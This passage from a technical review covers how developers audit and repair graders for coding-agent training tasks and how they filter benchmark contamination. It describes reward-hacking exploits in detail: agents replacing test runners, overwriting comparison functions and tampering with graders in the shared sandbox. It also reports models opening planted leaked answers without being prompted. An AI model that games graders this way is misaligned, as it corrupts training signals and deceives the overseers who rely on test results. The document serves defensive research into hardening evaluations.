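With the same prompt, the stronger model hacked more than twice as many tasks. It found 28, 29 and 28 hackable tasks in three runs, but not always the same ones. It hacked 35 of the 49 tasks in at least one run.

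When Sonnet 5.5 couldn't see the reference solution, it often wrote the correct fix while trying to cheat. Of its 91 passing patches, 28 (31%) matched the reference apart from trivial differences such as spacing and comments. When it could see part of the reference, only 6 of its 141 passing patches matched. If a bug needs only a small change, the shortest patch that passes the tests may be the proper fix. Sonnet 5.5 may also have memorized some fixes, since the benchmark is public. A developer who didn't compare passing patches with the reference would mistake these fixes for exploits and could discard sound tasks.

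A patch can differ from the reference solution and still be valid, so the last column of the table counts a task only if the difference appears on a case that the instruction describes. Between 8% and 58% of the same 49 tasks are hackable, depending on the attacker and the standard. A hackability rate therefore means little without the attacker's name, what the attacker could see and how many attempts it had.

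High pass rates on the tasks an audit flags are weak evidence that those tasks can be hacked. Across 134 published sets of results, models' pass rates were 28.6 percentage points higher on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could hack than on other tasks of similar difficulty. But the gap was almost as large, at 27.1 points, for all tasks on which Sonnet 5.5 produced any passing patch, including correct fixes. Most of the gap therefore reflects how easy the tasks are to pass, with or without cheating.

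Rajan later used Sonnet 5.5 to attack newer benchmarks, once without access to the tests and once with it. A shortcut counted only if it failed a new test that the reference solution passed. In SWE-Bench Pro V2, 23 of 100 sampled tasks were still hackable after the engineers' repairs. Another 35 had a passing patch, but the checks could not determine whether it was correct. In Terminal-Bench 4.1, only 2 of 62 tasks were hackable, and only when the attacker could read the grader.

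### Flaws in shared grading code

Many tasks share the code that runs their tests and records the reward, so a single flaw there can make all of them hackable. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built an agent called BenchJack to find such flaws. It has access to the benchmark's code and works in three stages:

1. It maps every point at which the grader handles something that the solver can change.
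2. It scans for eight classes of flaw, such as answers within the solver's reach, weak text matching and a grader that runs in the solver's sandbox.
3. It builds an exploit that earns the highest score it can without solving any task, using only information and actions available to a solver.

BenchJack achieved near-perfect scores on nine of ten existing benchmarks without solving any tasks. One of the nine was Terminal-Bench, where the blind search had found shortcuts in 13 of 89 tasks in one paper and 47 in another. These results are compatible because the blind search looked for weaknesses in individual tasks, while BenchJack exploited a weakness in the grading set-up the tasks share.

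BenchJack reported 219 flaws in total, most of which affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. The agent identified these flaws itself and built only one exploit for each benchmark, so some of them may be harmless.

It makes sense to audit a training pool's shared grading code before attacking individual tasks. One audit can cover thousands of tasks, and an undetected flaw could corrupt the reward on all of them.

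### Corrupting the reference output

An attacker searches for an easy way to earn the reward, so it can overlook a grader that is too lenient. Grader mutation tests for leniency directly. Without using a model, a program corrupts copies of the reference solution's output in known ways and submits each copy to the grader, which should reject them all.

Rajan tried both methods on Terminal-Bench-Science, whose tasks ask for scientific results such as fitted parameters or reconstructed maps. An attacking agent had one attempt of up to an hour at each task. It had to work out what the grader might check without reading the tests, and try at least three kinds of shortcut. It earned no reward on any of the 61 tasks that finished.

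For the mutation test, Rajan ran 780 corrupted outputs through the graders of 40 tasks. The corruptions included scaling the values, adding noise, shuffling rows and inserting missing values. Five graders (12.5%) were too loose. Four accepted results with larger errors than the task's stated precision allowed. The fifth checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it accepted tables with all the locations missing.

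The attacking agent had finished four of these five tasks and failed all four. This is plausible, because a loose tolerance helps only a solver whose answer is already nearly right. During training, a grader with a loose tolerance would mainly reward honest mistakes. For example, one grader accepted a map whose values were 34% too high, so a solver with a scaling error could earn full reward.

Unlike the counterexamples in *RoMA*, the corrupted outputs don't come from the agent that wrote the grader. But mutation needs a reference output and tests only the corruptions on its list. Someone who knows the field also has to decide how much error is acceptable, which is why Rajan left the map's grader unrepaired.

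### Planting shortcuts on purpose

The catch rate of these audits is unknown, because nobody knows how many shortcuts the attackers missed. One way to measure it is to plant known shortcuts. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) adds a folder containing the reference solution and the tests to each of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks. A monitoring program records any access to those files, so no judge is needed.

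They used these tasks to study solvers that nobody had told to cheat. With the original instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol accessed the files in 34.5% of tasks, GLM-5.2 in 44.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 47.7%. A general warning to avoid unintended solutions lowered the rate to 15.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 25.0% for GLM-5.2, but Gemini's rose to 59.8%.

Not every access is cheating, since a note in the folder describes the files but doesn't forbid reading them. In the runs with the general warning, half of the first accesses happened in the first quarter of the attempt, when a solver may just be exploring. Still, solvers often open leaked answers without being prompted, so a leak like this would probably affect training.

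A developer could give the same tasks to an attacking agent and measure what share of the planted shortcuts it finds. That share would be the agent's catch rate for leaked files, but it would probably overestimate the catch rate for subtler flaws.

### Filtering a training pool

Reflection used attacking agents to find tasks to remove from its training pool. For terminal tasks, the *Beam Model Technical Report* describes an agent that received a full list of shortcut classes and tried to earn full reward with a wrong or insufficient solution. Reflection removed every task the agent hacked.

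For code tasks, another agent listed the requirements in the instruction and starting code before it looked at the hidden tests. It then checked whether the tests enforced each requirement and tried to write incomplete or incorrect solutions that would pass. A shortcut counted only if a solver could have found it without seeing the tests. This rule lets the agent use the tests to search efficiently without faulting a task for a shortcut that no solver would find.

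Some of Reflection's synthetic tasks ask the solver to rebuild a feature that an agent has removed from a working project. On these tasks, attacking agents also searched the sandbox for surviving copies of the removed code or tests and tried to use them to pass.

Reflection doesn't report how many tasks these agents removed or how many of those were sound. The developers removed more tasks after seeing new reward hacks during training, so the agents had missed some shortcuts.

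Discarding hackable tasks also removes more of the dataset as attackers improve. Claude Opus 5 could hack all 102 of Zeng and colleagues' Terminal-Bench tasks after reading their graders, so discarding every hackable task would have left none. With an attacker that strong, a developer can keep a usable dataset only by repairing the graders.

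## Repairing a grader and checking the repair

A developer who finds a shortcut can discard the task or repair its grader. Discarding takes little effort and adds no new fault, so it makes sense when a builder model can easily write a replacement. It works badly when most tasks have shortcuts.

In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) compared removing flawed tasks during training with repairing them. Each of their 256 coding tasks had a deliberate weakness, such as a test file that the solver could edit. In one run, they removed a task as soon as a detector flagged a passing rollout, and by step 55 only five tasks were left. In another, a model repaired the flagged tasks. They tested both trained models on 120 new tasks, with eight attempts at each. The model trained with repairs solved 46.7% of the tasks at least once, compared with 21.7% for both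 the model trained with removals and one trained with no defence.

This is close to the worst case for discarding tasks, because every task was hackable by design. Some flags were also false alarms, and one false alarm is enough to remove a task. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of honest rollouts, a task with 16 honest rollouts has a 56% chance of removal. Dropping only the flagged rollouts and keeping the tasks worked much better, at 40.0%. Discarding tasks also tends to remove the hard ones first. Without any defence, cheating emerged 2.4 times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones.

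### How a repair can reject honest work

A repair makes the grader stricter, so it can turn a false accept into a false reject. In the merge task from the first section, a solver could pass by deleting the logging code and its tests. Two possible repairs both stop this:

| Added test | Reference solution | Exploit | Honest merge with the functions in another order |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Compares the merged file with the reference line by line | 1 | 0 | 0 |
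| Runs both features and checks the results | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The bad repair and the good one differ only in the last column. A developer who tested each repair only on the reference solution and the exploit would accept both repairs.

It isn't always clear whether a stricter test is fair. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified. One task in that benchmark is to pass a database password through an environment variable. The original test used only text passwords, so it accepted 25 patches that fail on a numeric one. A new test with a numeric password rejects these patches, which is fair only if the program has to support numeric passwords.

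Yu and colleagues' pipeline looks for over-strict tests in two ways. A model rewrites tests that depend on details of the reference solution, and the pipeline runs the tests on variants of the reference that three models have judged equivalent. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that the researchers inspected all 500 tasks and still found 53 with new tests tied to the reference's particular behaviour. They revised or removed those tests before the main evaluation.

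*SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often model-written tests make both kinds of error. Coding agents wrote test suites for 619 tasks from human-made benchmarks. The researchers ran each suite on the unfixed code, the reference solution and an average of 45 other correct patches and 89 wrong ones per task. The benchmarks' own tests determined which patches counted as correct.

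GPT-5.6 Sol's suites rejected 88.6% of the wrong patches but accepted only 50.2% of the correct ones. On 59.3% of tasks, its suite failed on the unfixed code and passed on the reference. Fewer than one in six of those suites, or 9.2% of all tasks, also judged every other patch correctly. One suite, for the web server Caddy, required an error when a list of addresses was empty, although neither the instruction nor the official tests require one. That suite rejected about half of the correct patches.

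### The hacker-fixer loop

Zhong and colleagues automated repair with three agents: a hacker, a fixer and a solver. For each task, the loop works as follows:

1. The solver attempts the original task up to four times. If it never passes, the task leaves the loop.
2. The hacker tries to earn full reward without doing the task. It has up to three attempts and can read summaries of its earlier failures. If all three fail, the loop ends.
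3. The fixer reads the record of the successful exploit and edits the tests or the container's files. It can't change the instruction or the reference solution.
4. The solver attempts the task honestly with the new grader. If it passes, the loop keeps the repair and returns to step 2. If it fails, the loop discards the repair, and the fixer tries again with the record of the failure.

The loop repeats up to ten times because a task can have several shortcuts, and the hacker looks for another when one is blocked. The hacker can read the grader for most of the run, which helps a weak model find flaws that a stronger one might find without seeing the grader. In the June 2026 experiments, Gemini 3 Flash was both hacker and fixer, and stronger models then attacked the repaired graders.

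### When the reference solution was the only check

The first experiment used KernelBench, a human-made benchmark in which solvers write fast programs for graphics processors. To save computation, Zhong and colleagues checked each repair with only the reference solution and no solver. They then tested the repaired grader on one task, because all the tasks share the same grading code. Gemini 3.1 Pro made 133 attacks based on 15 publicly reported exploits.

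| Grader | Known exploits that succeed | Honest programs accepted, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Honest programs accepted, Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 62% | 98% | 90% |
| After the loop | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| After the loop and a corrective edit | 0% | 98% | 92% |

The loop stopped every attack, but its final grader also rejected every honest program. Many solvers compile their code with `load_inline`, a standard function that the task's instructions demonstrate. One repair, meant to stop submitted programs from inspecting the grader, also broke `load_inline`. The reference solution still passed because it doesn't use that function.

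The researchers then showed the fixer one honest program that the grader had rejected and asked for the smallest edit that would make the grader accept it. The fixer relaxed two restrictions. One had blocked `load_inline`, and the other had broken programs that manage their own connection to a mathematics library, a style that Claude Opus 4.7 preferred. Known exploits still failed after the edit.

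The second experiment covered 77 Terminal-Bench tasks and used a model as the solver. The success rate of known exploits fell from 50% to 39%, and the success rate of attacks without hints fell from 39% to 17%. But the share of honest attempts that passed also fell, from 76.1% to 65.2%. Some of the newly rejected attempts may have contained errors that the old tests missed, but others were probably correct. In a task about debugging logistic regression, the fixer added a test that compared gradients with a reference. The test blocked faked results but also rejected solutions that added regularization, a common technique that changes the gradients.

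Testing a repaired grader on one honest solution is a weak check, because a grader that rejects a tenth of honest solutions still has a 90% chance of accepting that one.

### Sharing repairs across tasks

When tasks use the same grading code, a repair to one can protect the others. Fixers in the June loop put general repairs in a shared repository, and the loops for other tasks copied them. The final grader for the KernelBench task that the researchers tested contained repairs from 13 other tasks and none from its own loop.

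Lu, Mao and colleagues measured the effect of copying repairs between tasks with a similar set-up. Repairing each task separately before training fixed only 9 of their 256 tasks, and copying those repairs brought the total to 192. The remaining 64 had weaknesses that the untrained model didn't exploit. When repairs continued during training, 11 original repairs and their copies covered all 256 tasks.

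Sharing repairs between tasks also spreads mistakes. In one round of the KernelBench experiment, the fixer tried a program that used `load_inline`, saw it fail and corrected the grader. In later rounds, it copied the faulty version back from other tasks. Each copied repair therefore needs to be checked on the task that receives it.

### Grading in a separate sandbox

In the June experiment on Terminal-Bench, the grader ran in the same container as the solver. All eight known exploits used there took advantage of this, for example by replacing the Python program that runs the tests. A fixer can add defences against such tampering one at a time, but running the grader in a separate sandbox prevents most of it.

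Zeng and colleagues set up this separation automatically. Their system runs the reference solution in a temporary container and records which files change. It uses this record to list the outputs the grader needs. When a solver finishes, the system copies only the listed files into a fresh container and grades them there.

The list of files passed to the grader is part of the defence against cheating, because a list that is too broad lets a solver pass in altered tests or tools. But the list must still include the files that an honest solution needs. The first list is deliberately broad, usually including the whole working folder, and the fixer can narrow it later.

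A separate sandbox does not fix weak tests, and it offers less protection when the grader has to run the submitted program. On KernelBench, for example, the grader has to run the solver's code to time it.

### The October results

Zeng and colleagues combined the separate sandbox with a stricter loop and ran it for up to 15 rounds. GPT-5.6 Luna was both hacker and fixer, and the hacker could always read the grader. A repair had to pass three checks:

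- A model reviews the edit and rejects it if it weakens a real test or changes what the task requires.
- The new grader must accept every solution in a stored collection, which includes the reference solution and earlier honest attempts by weaker models.
- A fresh solver, which sees neither the grader nor the reference solution, must complete the task.

The system adds new honest solutions to the collection when they pass. It also checks that the stored solutions are legitimate, since the original grader might have accepted a shortcut.

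The table gives the share of individual attempts by Claude Opus 5 that succeeded on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks.

| Grader | Honest attempts | Blind attacks | Attacks with known exploits | Attacks with access to the grader |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Separate sandbox only | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| Loop only | 91.2% | 33.3% | 82.0% | 92.8% |
| Both | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

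The sandbox provides most of the protection against known exploits, which mainly tamper with the programs that run the tests. Against blind attacks, the sandbox and the loop are about equally effective alone and more effective together.

The sandbox alone lowers the success rate of an attacker that can read the grader by 3.2 percentage points, and the loop alone lowers it by 6.5. Together they lower it by 36.2 points. A likely reason is that the loop's repairs are of little use while an attacker can tamper with them, and the sandbox prevents much of that tampering.

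Even with both, Opus 5 hacked 71.6% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts when it could read the grader, and 17.6% in blind attacks. Because a solver in training makes many more attempts, even the lower figure may understate the risk. Luna could solve all 102 tasks, so the results may not hold for harder ones.

Repeated attacks exposed weaknesses that a single repair missed. In a task to fix the astronomy library Astropy, the fixer first stopped solvers from submitting their own tests. The hacker then replaced the function that the tests used to compare numbers. When the fixer wrote a new comparison function, the hacker overwrote it too, so the fixer put the comparisons directly into the tests. After further rounds, Opus 5, with access to the grader, failed in all three attacks. It succeeded in all three against a version that the fixer had repaired only once, after seeing a collection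 of attacks.

Without any checks on repairs, the loop lowered Opus 5's honest success rate to 71.2%. Removing just one check lowered the rate by at most 3.6 points, so the checks overlap, but they don't catch exactly the same faults. For example, in a task to build an image classifier, a repair passed on all 11 stored solutions, but the fresh solver then wrote a correct program that needed a file missing from the list of outputs. The system rejected the repair, and the fixer added the file.

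### Machine-generated tasks and the cost of repair

Zeng and colleagues also repaired 155 tasks from SETA, the automatically generated collection, where the loop worked less well. With both the sandbox and the loop, Opus 5's attack success rate fell from 90.1% to 35.1% in blind attacks and from 98.9% to 74.2% with access to the grader. Its honest success rate fell from 95.3% to 90.3%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 92.5% to 84.5%. The sandbox alone had not lowered Opus 5's honest rate, so the loop's repairs probably caused that model's drop.

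The recorded model calls cost about $1.65 per SETA task and $1.45 per Terminal-Bench task, excluding some review and judging calls. That is far less than developers pay for a carefully made task, but it may be more than it costs to have a builder model write a replacement.

The 0% on KernelBench in the June test came from attackers that had never seen the grader. In the October results, on 53 KernelBench tasks, Opus 5's blind attacks again fell to 0% after the repairs, but 81.1% of its attacks with access to the grader still succeeded.

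### Most repair tests failed on the reference solution

Rajan's experiment checking a judge's verdicts also evaluated a simpler kind of repair, adding tests that block a known exploit. It used 11 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, eight of which were truly hackable. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the tests, and in one run a program first ran each one on the reference solution. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed, so adding any of them to the grader would have made it reject the reference solution.

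The mistakes were often basic. One test passed the same argument twice in one function call, which is an error in Python. Another expected a function that encodes special characters to decode them.

Without this check, tests confirmed only one of the seven repairs that the judge had endorsed. With the check, tests confirmed two of the five endorsed repairs, but a mistake in the pipeline makes the runs hard to compare. A later job had overwritten the file of exploits, so 19 of the 20 exploits that the second run tried to block were not the ones Rajan had verified. The pipeline gave no error, and Rajan found the mistake only by running the tests on the original exploits.

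Rajan's later pipeline did much better. It started from 324 wrong fixes that had earned the reward in training data from SWE-smith, whose tasks come from deliberately broken code. For 290 of them (90%), a model wrote a test that the reference solution passed and the wrong fix failed. The pipeline also produced such tests for all nine wrong fixes in a sample from another training dataset, Open-SWE-Traces.

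These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier figure of one in seven, because the later pipeline had to block only one wrong fix at a time. It also started from inputs on which the wrong fix and the reference solution gave different results, which probably made the tests easier to write.

Two uncertainties remain about the 290 tests. Models, not people, judged that the fixes were wrong. The pipeline also required only that each test accept at least one correct solution, so some tests may reject other correct solutions, as the line-by-line comparison in the merge task does.

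### A rule for accepting repairs

A developer should accept a new grader *g* only if

*g*(*r*) = 1, *g*(*h*) = 1 for every *h* in *H*, and *g*(*x*) = 0 for every *x* in *X*

Here *r* is the reference solution, *H* is a varied set of honest solutions, and *X* contains every known exploit, including those that earlier repairs blocked. If the repair only adds a test, the same conditions apply to that test, except that it doesn't have to fail on every exploit in *X*, only on those it is meant to block.

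A larger *H* is more likely to catch a repair that rejects honest solutions. If solutions were independent, a repair that rejects a tenth of honest solutions would pass a check with 11 of them 31% of the time, and a check with 29 of them 5% of the time. Variety matters at least as much, because a hundred programs that avoid `load_inline` would not have exposed the KernelBench fault. *H* should include solutions from several models and at least one written after the repair by a solver that hasn't seen the grader.

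As Rajan recommends, a crash or a skipped test should also count against the repair, even when the expected reward is 0.

The rule also gives some protection against false alarms. If a detector mistakes an honest solution for an exploit, a repair has to reject that solution while accepting other honest ones, which should be difficult when they all behave correctly. In two training runs, Lu, Mao and colleagues' version of the rule rejected all 448 repair attempts that began with a false alarm. The protection isn't complete, because an over-strict test can accept the stored solutions and still reject the flagged one.

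If no repair meets the rule after a fixed number of attempts, the developer should discard the task. Zhong and colleagues describe a task that no test could fix. The solver has to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but inside the container, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion.

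## Removing tasks that overlap with evaluation benchmarks

A task that runs correctly, grades fairly and resists every known exploit can still be too close to a benchmark item. Training on such a task can inflate the benchmark score. It can also leave the developer with a worse model, because developers use the same scores to decide which version to keep, as NVIDIA points out in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the report on its open models.

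### How benchmark items get into generated tasks

A builder model has probably seen many public benchmarks in its training data and may reproduce items from them without being asked. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of the open model Olmo 3 and found at least one equivalent item for every problem they checked in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises. A builder trained on similar data could repeat much of this material.

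Overlap can also come from the seeds, the documents that a builder turns into tasks. Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues (2026), in *MiST*, had a model rewrite public cybersecurity records as training data, but several security benchmarks draw on the same records. Before generating anything, the researchers removed vulnerability records that appear in parts of the benchmark CTI-Bench. They also removed code records whose fixes appear in the test or validation data of another benchmark, PrimeVul. These checks compare identifiers, so rewording the text later does not affect them.

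The same approach suits tasks mined from real code, because two datasets can mine the same change to the same project. A developer can compare project names and commit identifiers before building any containers. (Deleting issue references from instructions, as Prime Intellect did for SWE-rebench V2, makes the published fix harder to find but leaves a duplicate task in place.)

Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a logic puzzle benchmark on which the Olmo team reported scores. The team has since corrected this. During reinforcement learning, the model's score rose from 28.4% to 32.9%, which Spiesberger and colleagues attribute largely to the copies. However, it had risen more, from 18% to 28.4%, in the previous training stage, where they found no copies.

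### Four degrees of overlap

Suppose a benchmark contains this problem: "A tank holds 240 litres and drains at 8 litres a minute. How long does it take to empty?"

| Overlap | Training problem | What it could teach |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | The same text | The answer, 30 minutes |
| Paraphrase | Water leaves a full 240-litre tank at 8 litres every minute. After how many minutes is it empty? | The answer |
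| New numbers | A tank holds 350 litres and drains at 7 litres a minute. How long does it take to empty? | The method, in the same setting |
| Same narrow skill | A printer has 300 pages to print and prints 12 a minute. When will it finish? | Dividing an amount by a rate |

The first two clearly compromise the benchmark item. The last is ordinary practice unless the training data contains thousands of such problems and the benchmark contains few of any other kind.

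### Matching runs of words

The cheapest check on the text itself looks for n-grams, or runs of *n* consecutive words, that a training task shares with a benchmark question. One way to score the overlap is

overlap = (runs in the question that also appear in the task) / (all runs in the question)

The tank problem has 19 words, so it contains seven 13-word runs and twelve 8-word runs. The version with new numbers shares none of the 13-word runs and three (25%) of the 8-word runs. Shorter runs catch more edited copies but also match more stock phrases.

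Ovadia and colleagues remove a sample if it shares even one 13-word run with any benchmark's questions, answers or instructions, ignoring capital letters and punctuation. Their full set of checks removed about 3.78% of candidate samples. Some of these may not have been copies of test questions, because one match with a benchmark's standard instructions is enough for removal. Ovadia and colleagues acknowledge that paraphrases can escape the filter.

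Some benchmark items are too short for a 13-word check. One MBPP problem reads "Write a function to sort a dictionary by value", which is nine words, so running the check on the problem text would miss even an exact copy.

### A duplicate that shares almost no wording

Spiesberger and colleagues give a real example of a duplicate that word matching can't find. An MBPP problem asks for the largest surplus of 0s over 1s in any substring of a binary string. A problem in Olmo 3's training data asks for the largest sum of any contiguous part of a list of integers. The longest run of words the two statements share is "write a function", but one solution works for both:

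```python
def max_subarray_sum(values):        # the training problem
    best = current = 0
    for v in values:
        current = max(0, current + v)
        best = max(best, current)
    return best

def largest_surplus(bits):           # the benchmark problem
    return max_subarray_sum([1 if b == "0" else -1 for b in bits])

print(largest_surplus("1001000"))    # 4
```

The second function replaces each 0 with 1 and each 1 with −1, then calls the first. For "1001000", the list is −1, 1, 1, −1, 1, 1, 1, and its last six numbers have the largest sum, 4.

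Much smaller changes can also defeat the check. The MBPP statement has 25 words, so every 13-word run in it includes the thirteenth word, "0s". Changing that word to "zeros" leaves no 13-word match.

Spiesberger and colleagues call this kind of overlap soft contamination. They ran published filters on the duplicates they had confirmed in Olmo 3's data, including duplicates of CodeForces competitive-programming problems.

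| Filter | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---:|---:|
| 13-word runs, as for GPT-3 | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| 50-character matches, as for GPT-4 | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| Full Olmo 3 procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Full Claude Opus 4.5 procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All tested filters together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

These duplicates had already passed through Olmo 3's own filtering, so the table understates how well word matching works on unfiltered data. Still, most developers appear to rely on word matching. Spiesberger and colleagues surveyed the disclosed methods for nine models or model families, and every named method compared text directly. Developers who gave a length matched runs of 10 to 20 words. Only the Gemini 2.5 report mentioned a check based on meaning, and it gave no details.

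### Comparing embeddings

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity between vectors *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

A cosine similarity of 1 means that two embedding vectors point in the same direction. Comparing embeddings can reveal paraphrases and translations, but it takes more computation. Spiesberger and colleagues needed about two days on eight H100 processors to embed 260 GB of text.

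Embedding similarity is an imperfect guide to duplication, because texts on the same topic or in the same style also score highly. Among the CodeForces and MBPP pairs that Spiesberger and colleagues examined, almost none with a similarity below 0.35 were duplicates, compared with 60% to 85% of those above 0.8. A developer who removed everything above 0.8 would discard many tasks that aren't duplicates and miss many duplicates with lower scores. Embeddings therefore work better for choosing which pairs a judging model should read than for deciding which tasks to remove.

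### How NVIDIA screened the Nemotron 3.5 data

In October 2026, NVIDIA described a procedure that combines all three methods. It compared the data for supervised training and reinforcement learning with 30 benchmarks:

1. It reduces each sample to its problem statement and strips standard wording that recurs across the sample's dataset.
2. It measures what share of each benchmark question's 8- and 13-word runs appear in the sample. It also splits both texts into overlapping windows of 512 bytes and takes the highest cosine similarity between any two windows, so a question buried in a long text can still match.
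3. For each question, it shortlists the 20 samples with the highest combined score and the top two on each signal. A shortlisted pair goes to a judging model if its cosine similarity is at least 0.75 or its word overlap is at least 0.5.
4. Claude Opus 4.6 reads both texts, labels their relationship and rates the unfair advantage from 0 to 4.
5. The procedure removes the sample if any of its pairs has a contaminating label and a severity of 3 or 4.

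Four labels count as contaminating: direct copy, paraphrase, answer leakage (solving the training problem yields the benchmark's answer), and method leakage (the same method works and only surface details or numbers differ). Sharing only a topic or format does not count.

The procedure removed 20,671 samples, including 5,878 from reinforcement learning. These were only about 0.09% of the data, but they matched 1,808 benchmark questions, or 6.0% of the total, and about a quarter of the problems in the mathematics benchmark MATH-500. The share of training data removed is therefore a poor measure of how badly a benchmark was compromised.

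These figures imply about 23 million samples and 30,000 questions, or nearly 700 billion possible pairs. About 3% of the pairs the judge checked were severe cases, which suggests that it checked roughly 700,000. The shortlist makes it practical to use a strong judge by greatly reducing the number of pairs to check.

Some of the removed samples were MATH-500 problems translated into Chinese. Others were Terminal-Bench tasks copied almost word for word into reinforcement learning prompts, with different file paths and added set-up instructions.

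To estimate how often each method detects overlap, NVIDIA tested it on benchmark questions altered in 13 ways, such as paraphrasing, translating, cropping and adding typos.

| Method used alone | Altered Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks found | Altered GPQA Diamond questions found |
|---|---:|---:|
| Word overlap of at least 0.5 | 26.3% | About a quarter |
| Cosine similarity of at least 0.85 | 61.2% | 47.4% |
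| Judge, severity of at least 3 | 87.5% | 79.1% |

The three methods together found 97.2% of paraphrased Terminal-Bench tasks but only 73.6% of those a model had rewritten in more general terms. NVIDIA counted every altered question as contaminated, even if the changes made it unrecognisable, so the true catch rates may be higher. The test did not specifically include new problems that need the same algorithm, like the binary-string example. Such problems were the most common kind of duplicate in the sample that Spiesberger and colleagues classified, at 63.2% for CodeForces and 42.9% for MBPP.

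The loss rate is also uncertain. The judge flagged only one of 12,763 unrelated questions, but these came from other benchmarks. Training tasks that practise the same skill as a benchmark item would be a harder test.

The procedure keeps any sample that isn't on the shortlist, so it could leave in some duplicates of popular problems. Spiesberger and colleagues found tens of duplicates for a typical MBPP problem, and up to about a hundred for some. The procedure also compares only problem statements, so it would miss a training environment that reuses a benchmark's files or tests under a new instruction.

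### What zero overlap means for TMax

Ivison and colleagues report only a word-matching check for TMax. They compared its task descriptions with Terminal-Bench and a related benchmark, TB Lite, and found no shared sequences of 13 words.

This is good evidence that the builder didn't copy long passages from those descriptions. NVIDIA's results show that such copying does happen, so the check is worth running. But it was unlikely to find much in TMax, because the builder wrote each task from a random combination of attributes, such as a domain, a set of skills and a type of user, instead of adapting an existing task.

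The result is weak evidence against paraphrases or tasks with the same solution. Suppose that 20 of the 13,565 tasks were semantic duplicates and that the check had a 6% chance of catching each one, about the rate for CodeForces duplicates. It would miss all 20 of them 29% of the time, or 98% of the time at the MBPP rate of 0.1%. Terminal tasks have longer descriptions than MBPP problems, so the true chance is hard to estimate, but zero matches is compatible with some duplication. Running NVIDIA's procedure on TMax would give a better answer.

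### How common soft contamination is

Spiesberger and colleagues searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its earlier training data. For each benchmark problem, they took up to 100 of the most similar texts from each of five datasets. They used Gemini 3 Flash to judge whether each text duplicated the problem, and Gemini 3 Pro to check the positive verdicts.

Researchers counted a training item as a duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the benchmark item. They found at least one duplicate for 75.9% of CodeForces problems and for all MBPP problems. The CodeForces figure is probably too low, because the search covered little of the earlier training data and the first judge missed 30.4% of the duplicates where the training problem was a broader version of the benchmark problem.

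The definition is broad, though, and MBPP is elementary. One of its problems amounts to picking the even numbers out of a list, a task that almost any collection of Python exercises would include. Full coverage of MBPP therefore doesn't imply that harder benchmarks are equally exposed. For MuSR, a set of long murder mysteries that require logical deduction, the search found no duplicates.

### What training on duplicates does to scores

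Spiesberger and colleagues measured the effect by splitting each benchmark in half, training Olmo 3 on copies or duplicates of one half, and testing it on both halves. The range for MuSR duplicates covers three ways of rewriting the stories.

| Training data | MuSR, trained half | MuSR, other half | MBPP, trained half | MBPP, other half |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No further training | – | 66.0% | – | 46.4% |
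| Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 63.0% | 48.8% |
| Semantic duplicates | 85.7–87.5% | 86.0–87.9% | 55.1% | 53.6% |
| Similar texts that are not duplicates | – | 65.3–68.6% | – | 48.8% |

On MuSR, the model improved as much on the half it had not trained on as on the half it had. Its accuracy on True Detective, another set of mysteries, stayed flat, so Spiesberger and colleagues call the improvement "shallow generalization". The flat accuracy is weak evidence that the model learned nothing broader, because it scored close to chance on True Detective throughout. The duplicates also came with reasoning written by Claude Opus 4.5, and gains were smaller with a weaker teacher, so part of the improvement may come from imitating a better solver.

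Results differed on the other benchmarks. Duplicates of MBPP problems also raised accuracy on HumanEval, a separate programming benchmark, from 55.3% to 67.0%. Reworded ZebraLogic puzzles barely helped, and one combination of changes lowered accuracy by more than eight points.

In a further experiment with a smaller dose, Spiesberger and colleagues put four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR puzzles into a set of 10,000 training examples. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 9.9 to 11.4 points higher on the other 125 puzzles than the same models trained without duplicates. Four duplicates per puzzle matches the estimated natural rate for MBPP, but the duplicates made up 5% of the training set, and the natural rate for MuSR appeared to be zero.

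All these experiments used supervised training on full solutions. Reinforcement learning gives the model only a reward, so duplicates could have a smaller or larger effect.

### When removal discards legitimate practice

A developer who removed every semantic duplicate of MBPP would remove much of the model's practice in elementary Python. The HumanEval result suggests that some of that practice teaches a skill the model can use elsewhere, so removing it could make the model worse just to keep the MBPP score uncontaminated.

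Deciding whether to remove a training problem is easier when it copies, paraphrases or translates a benchmark problem, because it reveals a particular answer and a builder can usually write a replacement. When only the numbers differ, the decision depends on what the benchmark tests. A training problem with the same method spoils a benchmark problem whose difficulty lies in discovering an unusual method, but does little harm if the method is ordinary division. NVIDIA's severity rating allows for this distinction, since a pair labelled "method leakage" leads to removal only if the judge considers the advantage serious.

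For the Git merge task described earlier, a developer should remove a version with the branches renamed. Keeping a task about resolving a different conflict in another project is normal practice, even if Terminal-Bench also contains a merge task.

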